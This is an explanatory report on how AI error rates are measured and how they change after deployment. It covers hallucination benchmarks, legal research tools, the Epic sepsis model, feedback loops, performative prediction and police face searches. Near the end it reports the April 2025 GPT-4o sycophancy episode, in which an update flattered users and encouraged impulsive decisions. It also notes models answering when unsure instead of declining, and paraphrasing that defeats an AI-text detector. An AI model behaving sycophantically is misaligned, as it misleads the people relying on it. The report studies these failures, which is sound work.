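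In April 2025, OpenAI reported that two newer reasoning models hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, its in-house set of questions about people. The hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3, and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o3's higher rate to the model making more claims overall, both true and false. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and o1 47%. If the hallucination and accuracy rates have the same denominator, o1 gave no definite answer to 37% of the questions and o3 to 8%.

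This was one test on one subject, and o4-mini was a small model with less knowledge to draw on. Later models did much better on questions about people, at least in one informal check. Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist based in Sweden, asked 29 models about his own career, and OpenAI's GPT-5 family invented nothing. However, the check was fairly easy, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, also passed it.

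OpenAI's more recent figures show a further drop of uncertain size. When the company announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its web page first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours later the page listed 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI kept changing the figures after that. The company described the changes as fixes to make the numbers represent its best estimate of performance. Astra's rate is much lower than Sol's in both versions, but an adjustment to the measurement more than halved Astra's reported rate.

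### Two hallucination rates for the models of late 2026

A hallucination rate can mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is an ordinary error rate, or as a share of only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The second measure describes what a model does when it lacks the right answer, and it can be high even if the model is seldom wrong.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes the second kind of error rate for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test is deliberately hard, and when Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*,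 only three leading models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

The table converts the published figures into both rates. The figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku come from Jackson and colleagues, those for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those in the last two rows come from the firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
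|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (late 2026) | at most about 65% | at most 4% | 4% |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell from about half of all questions to about an eighth. Before testing the last two models, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger. Among questions the models didn't answer correctly, the share they answered wrongly instead of declining fell much less, from 81% to 57%. Most of the gain came from answering more questions correctly, and a smaller part from declining more often.

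Fable 5.1 followed the pattern Zhou and colleagues had described. It gave slightly more right answers than Fable 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, because it attempted more questions that it could not answer. The two changes cancelled out in the net score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when unsure, which raised the share of questions it got wrong, rather than left unanswered, to 50% of those it did not answer correctly, according to The Decoder.

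Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes the opposite approach. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls it the least likely to hallucinate, which is true of the rate that Artificial Analysis publishes. That rate doesn't show how many questions the model answers correctly, but the net scores set an upper limit. Versions of Fable 5.2 take the top three places, with 64 points or more. Carbon is not among them, so it must have answered about 65% of the questions or fewer correctly. If it had answered 70% correctly with a hallucination rate of 4%, its net score would have been about 69 and it would have come first.

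Which of the two is better depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains, Fable 5.2 is ahead with its 67 points. If it costs nine times as much, as in the strictest scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues suggest, Fable 5.2 drops to 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Carbon would have about 52 points if it answers 65% correctly. Someone looking up drug doses may prefer Carbon, and someone collecting ideas to check later may prefer Fable. (A model told about the penalty in advance might of course decline more often.)

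Small models can have a low rate of wrong answers among the questions they don't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported that LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, is third on the current list with 8%, and that the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B was first on an earlier version with 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score 0%, because the rate counts wrong answers but not abstentions.

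The figures also depend on how each model is run. When a safety filter flags a request, Anthropic's servers sometimes pass it to a different model. According to Artificial Analysis' report on Fable 5 (2026), this happened with 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to that model. The published rate therefore describes a combination of two models, as customers would also experience it.

How often models hallucinate also depends on the type of question. *HalluScore* (2026) finds that every model it tested hallucinated on questions with a false premise or confusing wording, while plain knowledge questions caused the fewest hallucinations. A question with a false premise might ask, for example, why a judge dissented from a ruling she supported.

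### Legal research tools

After early chatbots gave some lawyers invented cases that ended up in court filings, several companies advertised legal research tools that were supposed to solve the problem. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine finds relevant documents in a legal database and a language model writes an answer using them. This should help most with rare facts, since the model no longer has to recall them. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that the method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Other advertising promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

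In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims at Stanford. They publicly registered more than 200 legal questions, put them to three commercial tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024, and graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. It counted as incomplete if it failed to address the question or gave no source.

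| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17–19% | 45–50% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it had no legal database, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Tools with retrieval hallucinated less often, but none had a rate close to zero. Ask Practical Law AI seems as safe as Lexis+ AI when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions, because it left most questions without a proper answer. Nearly half of the direct answers it gave were hallucinated.

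Retrieval did not remove the errors because many of them did not involve invented cases. A vendor can keep a promise that every citation leads to a real document and still give a lawyer a wrong answer. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, Robers v. United States, for the opposite of what it held. It also generated the impossible claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI applied a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

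Answer length explains part of the gap between the tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. If errors were equally likely at every word, about 31% of direct answers from Lexis+ AI would contain a hallucination at Westlaw's length, instead of 21%. This increase is a little under half of the gap.

Each tool's measured error rate could easily be off by several points, because a fourth person who independently graded 48 of the responses agreed with the original grades 85% of the time. Magesh and colleagues also chose some questions to be difficult, for example by including false premises. That choice does not seem to have inflated the error rates, because the tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and did worse on the kinds of questions lawyers ask in practice. The results on false premises differ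 from those of *HalluScore*, perhaps because a retrieved document can contradict a mistaken question.

The study refutes what the companies claimed in 2024, but it does not show the error rates of their products in late 2026. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study because it appears to cover older versions of the products. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and the legal tools have probably improved with them.

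Newer legal tests are stricter. Artificial Analysis now runs one with Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, in which models carry out 120 tasks. Graders check each piece of work against its source documents and give no credit if it contains even one material hallucination, even when it meets every other requirement.

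## Changed conditions after deployment

A system can make more errors after its release even if nobody changes it. Training gives it a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs that worked well on past examples. The developer tests the rule on further examples, usually from the same places and period, and someone sets a threshold based on the results. The system keeps applying the same rule after release, so it can become less accurate if the inputs change or the right answers to them change. The outputs still look the same, so users may not notice that more of them are wrong.

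The size of this effect varies widely. Some medical models ranked patients almost as well on data from many years later as on recent data, while others became steadily less reliable within two years. One of the best-known failures of a medical model in use, that of a sepsis warning system, was due more to how its maker tested it than to any later change.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift can alter the mix of inputs, the base rate, or the relation between an input and its correct answer.

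New equipment or new settings can change the mix of inputs. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* describes a test of a commercial program that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on CT scans of the brain. The researchers scanned a physical model of a patient with three aneurysms while varying the radiation dose and the method of turning the measurements into an image. The program gave stable results at medium doses. Below 7 or 8 milligray, depending on the method, its results became inconsistent, although neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms at any dose above 2. A hospital that lowers its radiation dose to protect patients could therefore make the program less reliable without touching it. (The program also labelled one of the three aneurysms in only 2.4% of cases. That is a weakness it had from the start, not an effect of changed conditions.)

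Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, can do more damage. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* covers models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen caller who hung up than to one who stayed on the line. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. After the call centre reorganised its staff, fewer callers hung up, and some models trained on earlier calls scored only 0.32 to 0.38. They did worse than guessing because callers with the old warning signs had become less likely than others to hang up. Models trained on calls from after the reorganisation reached 0.72 to 0.77. One of the old models reached 0.715 once the researchers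 gave it operational data about the call centre, so part of the problem was missing information about what had changed.

A new base rate changes how far people can trust a positive result, even if the system recognises ill and healthy people as well as before. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A specialist clinic uses it on 10,000 patients, and then a screening programme uses it on 10,000 members of the public, among whom the condition is much rarer.

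| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Overall error rate | 5.5% | 5.1% |

The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

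The screening programme gets a tenth as many correct alarms as the clinic, but slightly more false ones because it tests more healthy people. Its overall error rate is slightly lower. Someone who watched only that rate would conclude that the test was doing a little better, while the staff who respond to alarms would find that about five in six were false. (In a face search, false matches also become more likely as the database grows.)

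Real shifts often combine these kinds. When a hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the inputs and the base rate both change, and sensitivity and specificity may change with them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

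*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). With alerts set for scores of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), and only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had often already spotted the cases it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

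Most of the gap between these figures seems to come from different standards of correctness rather than from the model deteriorating after release. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official ones and disregarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

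The mix of patients also affected the model's performance. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the model and finds an AUROC of 0.65, so the poor result in Michigan was not due to chance.

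Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, after each system had tuned it. The old version ran silently on the same patients. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

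The new version is clearly better, but its performance still depends heavily on the hospital.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

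The false-alarm rate at MetroHealth, in Cleveland, was a third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis because the condition was much rarer there. If sepsis had been as common as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had it. Thresholds don't transfer well between hospitals either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own threshold of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

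The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases caught there to about 42%.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. According to Vaidya, an Epic spokesperson responded to the first version's poor results in the 2026 meta-analysis by saying that the studies mostly concerned first-generation models and pointing to the second version's better results. That reply is fair for hospitals that have switched, but the better results don't apply to those still using the first version.

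### Decay over time

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that error grew with the model's age in 91% of 128 combinations of model type and dataset. This is the most quoted figure on ageing models. They applied four common types of model to each of 32 datasets on the weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided its later error by its error at the time of training.

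The figure counts every combination in which the error grew, even slightly, and the simulations covered no deployed system. *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against treating the figure as an estimate of how many medical AI tools will deteriorate. In the simulations, some models stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simple linear model remained accurate, so the choice of model mattered as well as the data. Other models' errors rose and fell with the seasons, and did so more widely in models trained on only three months of data.

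A model that nobody alters gives the same output for the same input, so apart from chance its average error can rise only if the inputs or their correct answers change. This makes it hard to accept Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is separate from changes in the data. Their experiments do show that such changes can be too subtle to notice in a graph of the quantity the model predicts.

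*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides better evidence about systems in actual use. Kopanitsa followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. He used the AUROC to measure how well the systems ranked patients by risk, and he also measured calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk have the outcome. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means that predictions are too extreme, so the predicted risks of high-risk and low-risk patients differ by more than their real risks do.

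| System | AUROC before release | AUROC after the first six months | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

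All four got worse on both measures, and calibration generally worsened first. A ward that responds whenever the predicted risk passes a fixed level will then respond to too many or too few patients. The model may still rank patients almost as well as before, so a hospital that tracks only the AUROC would notice the problem late.

The decline was associated mainly with gaps in the data and had little connection with changes in the patients' demographics. Fields such as recent vital signs were more often empty when the model made its prediction, and laboratory results were more often still pending. This suggests that a change in how a hospital records its work can worsen a model's performance even if the same kinds of patients keep arriving. However, the study covers only four systems in one organisation, and the correlation does not establish the cause.

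Accuracy can also drop as soon as a system enters ordinary use. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* combines studies of programs that detect bleeding in the brain. The sensitivity of commercial programs was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in controlled validation, a relative fall of 8.1%. These figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 95% to about 87%, so the share of bleeds missed more than doubled. The validation studies may have included easier scans, in which case the programs never had the higher sensitivity in ordinary practice.

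Other studies found little or no decay. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model silently in nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system from March to August 2024. They calculated its performance each week and detected no drift. The definition of sepsis affected the results far more, with an AUROC of 0.85 under one official definition and 0.94 under another. But the study covered only five and a half months, and Vela and colleagues saw models that failed only after a year.

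*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* covers patients in Hong Kong's public hospitals from 2008 to 2018. The researchers trained a separate model on each year's patients through 2017 and tested every model on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data still predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the model trained on 2017 data. The signs that a patient in intensive care may die probably change slowly, because they depend more on the human body than on hospital routines.

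A model can become less useful even if its AUROC stays stable. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which emergency patients a hospital in Western Australia would admit, then simulated its use on 455,496 visits between 2018 and 2023. Its AUROC was 0.86 on the original data and averaged 0.875 in the later years. But its forecast of the number of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with almost nothing on the original data. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can stay high even when the model overestimates or underestimates total admissions. The original error is artificially low because it was measured on the data used to build the model, but the forecasts also got worse during the six years, especially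 between 2020 and 2022.

### Predictions that change their own data

An AI system can also itself change the data later used to evaluate or retrain it, because people act on its output.

Crime prediction is the standard example. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but last month the police happened to record 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. If a program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the patrols will find crime there and none in the other district. The gap in the records grows, and the program appears to have been right. If the program instead divides the patrols 51 to 49, new records will arrive in about the same proportion, so each district's share of recorded crime will on average stay the same.

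In 2016 Lum and Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police forces, to drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with many Black residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When they assumed that patrols would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the added records led it to predict an increasingly high risk of crime in the same places. Ensign and colleagues later analysed this feedback loop mathematically and found that including crimes reported by residents, which are recorded regardless of where police patrol, weakens the loop but does not remove it. Both studies rely on models of police behaviour, so they show how the loop works but do not measure its strength in any particular city.

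A successful warning makes a system look less accurate than it is. Suppose a sepsis model flags 300 patients. Without treatment, 60 of them would develop sepsis, as would 40 patients whom the model misses. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30 of them, so the records show 30 correct alarms instead of 60. The share of alarms that were correct appears to be 10% instead of 20%, and sensitivity appears to be 43% (30 of 70) instead of 60%. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new version would give low scores to patients like those whose sepsis was prevented.

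Warnings can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm can be recorded as a correct one. The rate of recorded sepsis did not change significantly at the four health systems after they introduced the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems because no clinician saw the scores, but a silent test cannot measure how a model performs once doctors respond to it.

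Language models can affect their successors' training data because their output ends up on the internet. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. If a model reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none mentions the disease (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any later model in the chain. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2024 Nature paper by training a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense.

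The result depends on discarding the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that errors stay limited if each generation's output is added to the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations when new data replace the old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level when the data accumulate. Accumulation is closer to practice, since developers have good reason to keep their older text. A general collapse of language models therefore seems unlikely, although rare facts could still become rarer in their training text.

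People also change their behaviour to get past a detector. Senders of junk email misspell the words that a filter looks for, and students who know their teacher uses an AI detector can reword AI-written essays. In a 2023 study by Krishna and colleagues, a paraphrasing program reduced the share of machine-written texts caught by the detector DetectGPT from 70.3% to 4.6%, with the false alarm rate on human writing held at 1%. An error rate measured before people knew about a detector may be a poor predictor of its performance afterwards.

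### When feedback loops settle

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give a general description of such loops. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises when people use that model. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on a single case z. The performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

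PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

E stands for an average. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, so changing θ changes only the predictions. In this formula θ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the cases it makes them on.

A developer who retrains repeatedly picks the model that best fits the data shaped by the current one, releases it, and repeats the process with new data. The process has settled when retraining returns the same model. Whether this happens depends on how strongly people respond to each model.

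Take an invented walk-in clinic that publishes a forecast of the day's visitors. People stay away when they expect a crowd, and the clinic uses each day's count as the next day's forecast. In one town the number of visitors is 150 minus half the forecast. In another town, where people respond more strongly, it is 220 minus 1.2 times the forecast. In both towns a forecast of 100 would be exactly right. Starting from a forecast of 110, the clinics get these results:

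| Forecast on day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker response (0.5) | 110 | 95 | 102.5 | 98.8 | 100.6 |
| Stronger response (1.2) | 110 | 88 | 114.4 | 82.7 | 120.7 |

In the first town, each error is half as large as the one before, so the forecasts approach 100. In the second town, each error is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so retraining every day makes the forecasts steadily worse.

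The general theorem has the same form. Let ε be the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let β measure how strongly a shift in the data affects the direction in which training pushes the model, and let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining settles on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For the clinics, β and γ are equal when the loss is half the squared error, so the ratio equals ε, with values of 0.5 and 1.2.

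The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and to have a single well-defined minimum, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee disappears if any assumption fails. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) works with a model's predictions instead of its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lists further results, including one for yes-or-no outcomes where predictions influence the outcome but not the inputs. Nobody is likely to know ε precisely, so these results are more useful for understanding feedback loops than for certifying that a particular one is safe.

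A feedback loop may settle on a bad model. If a crime-prediction program sends all patrols to one district, and the police record only what the patrols see, all recorded crime will be in that district. The program's prediction then matches the records perfectly, so retraining on those records does not correct it. Only information that does not depend on the program, such as a survey of crime victims or a few randomly assigned patrols, could reveal the mistake.

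### Updates that make a service worse

Many people use AI systems over the internet, where the supplier can change them at any time. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which involved replacing the language model.

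On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users said they preferred better answers. On March 26 it released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program also deleted it at every later turn of the session, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The company fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. It withdrew the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

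Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API noticed nothing, because the changes affected only the software around the models. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. The three changes also affected different users at different times, which made the resulting complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Anthropic found the problems only after customers had used a worse product for weeks.

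Server software can have the same effect. A faulty rollout worsened some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

Medical software also changes after approval. *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* (Carey) describes a comparison of two versions of a program, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease. Researchers ran both versions on the same 110 scans. The newer version moved 18 patients from the moderate category to the minimal one, which raised concerns that it was underestimating their risk, according to AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*. The difference alone does not show which version is right. But a doctor comparing a patient's new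 result with last year's could mistake the effect of the update for an improvement in the patient's heart, and the hospital could not simply switch back to the old version.

### Retraining and its limits

When conditions change, the model is usually retrained on newer data, and this often helps. In the Australian simulation, retraining every six months reduced the average error in the bed forecast from 7.4 to 4.0 beds a day. Retraining every three months gave an error of 4.5, which was not significantly different, so the hospital could have retrained half as often. But even with retraining, the error grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues point out that each new version was trained on all earlier data, so a recent change had little effect on it.

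Fraud detection shows a similar pattern. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compares fixed and retrained models over four successive periods. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches much of the fraud and raises few false alarms. The fixed model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the fixed one, but their scores also fell over time.

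Deciding how much old data to keep is difficult. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research on feedback loops in healthcare, in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. In the call centre, however, the oldest data were harmful after the reorganisation. Old data help when conditions change slowly or when a model's own influence has distorted the recent records, but they do harm when the relation between inputs and answers has changed abruptly. Before choosing the data, a developer has to know which of these has happened.

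Retraining also needs correct answers for recent cases, which may arrive late. In Kopanitsa's study, confirmed diagnoses for one system took two to eight weeks. Someone then has to check the data, then train and test the new version. A retrained model may also lose abilities the old one had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Vela and colleagues note that industries such as healthcare have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like these. These industries have to choose between keeping a model that may be out of date and replacing it with one that may have new faults.

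Some researchers instead try to keep models accurate for longer. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) presents a method that combines older models with a small amount of current data to construct a range of plausible future models. It then chooses the model that performs best in the worst case within that range. The researchers tested it on predictions of suicide risk from hospital records from 2005 to 2021, a period that included a change in diagnostic codes and the COVID-19 pandemic. Its performance declined less from year to year than that of the alternatives. The method can only protect against changes that resemble something in the range, and preparing for the worst case can reduce current accuracy.

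Retraining is the wrong remedy for some problems. If a model gets worse because laboratory results no longer reach it in time, retraining it on incomplete records may help it handle the gaps, but repairing the data connection would restore the missing results. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first and retraining only if that would address it.

Retraining can also introduce new errors, especially when the new data come from users' reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more eager to please, and it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had begun to reward the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes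 prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right, so this reward probably strengthened the tendency. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

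## Larger databases and lower thresholds in police face searches

Police face searches can produce more false matches if the database grows or the police lower the threshold for reporting a match, even if the software and the photographs stay the same. In October 2024 British police chiefs went back to a lower threshold on their national system, a month after learning that the system wrongly matched women and Black people more often than others.

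### One-to-many search

In a police face search, software compares a photograph of an unknown person (the "probe"), often a still from a security camera, with every face in a database (the "gallery"). It converts each face into a list of numbers, scores how closely each stored face resembles the probe, and returns the most similar faces to an operator. This is a one-to-many search, whereas a phone that unlocks for its owner compares one face with one stored face.

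The software may miss a person who is in the gallery, and when the person in the probe isn't there, every face it returns is wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who aren't in the gallery that return at least one match. Without a threshold this rate is 100%, because the software always returns the closest face in the gallery.

With a threshold, the rate depends on the size of the gallery. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f. It then avoids a false match in a single comparison with probability 1 − f. If the gallery holds N people, none of whom is the person sought, and the comparisons are independent, the software avoids a false match in all of them with probability (1 − f)^N. Therefore

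chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The table uses a false match rate of one in a million. Its last row is about the size of the UK's Police National Database, which has some 19 million photographs of people in custody according to the British government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of its face search. (POST, which writes research briefings for Parliament, gives a figure of over 16.5 million facial records.)

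| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 19 million | over 99.9999% | 19 |

As a database grows, searches for someone who isn't in it go from almost never returning an innocent person to practically always doing so, even with the same software and threshold. To bring the chance back down to 1% with 19 million faces, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in 1.9 billion comparisons.

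### How real algorithms depart from the formula

The formula uses the same false match rate for every comparison, but some faces resemble many others, and a blurred photograph can resemble almost anyone. Suppose that half of all probes have a false match rate of two in a million and the other half have a rate of zero. The average is still one in a million, but in a gallery of a million people, only about 43% of searches would return at least one false match, instead of 63%, and each of those searches would return more false matches on average. Using an average rate in the formula therefore overstates how many searches return a false match and hides how concentrated the errors are on certain faces.

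The accuracy of a face search depends more on how many people in the gallery share the sex and ethnic group of the person searched for than on the gallery's total size. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

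Developers can also build in a correction for database size. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests one-to-many algorithms on millions of photographs, and it has reported that some adjust their scores to the size of the database, so their false positive identification rate hardly rises as the database grows. However, a true match then also has to be closer to count.

Algorithms have become much better at finding the right person. In a NIST test published in 2018, using 26.6 million portrait photographs, the best algorithm failed in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. The best results have continued to improve as NIST has tested new entries. A 2019 NIST report found that many algorithms produced more false positives for Black women in one-to-many searches. Some did not, and those with the smallest differences between groups were also among the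 most accurate. Most of the photographs in these tests were fairly good portraits, but security cameras often produce worse images.

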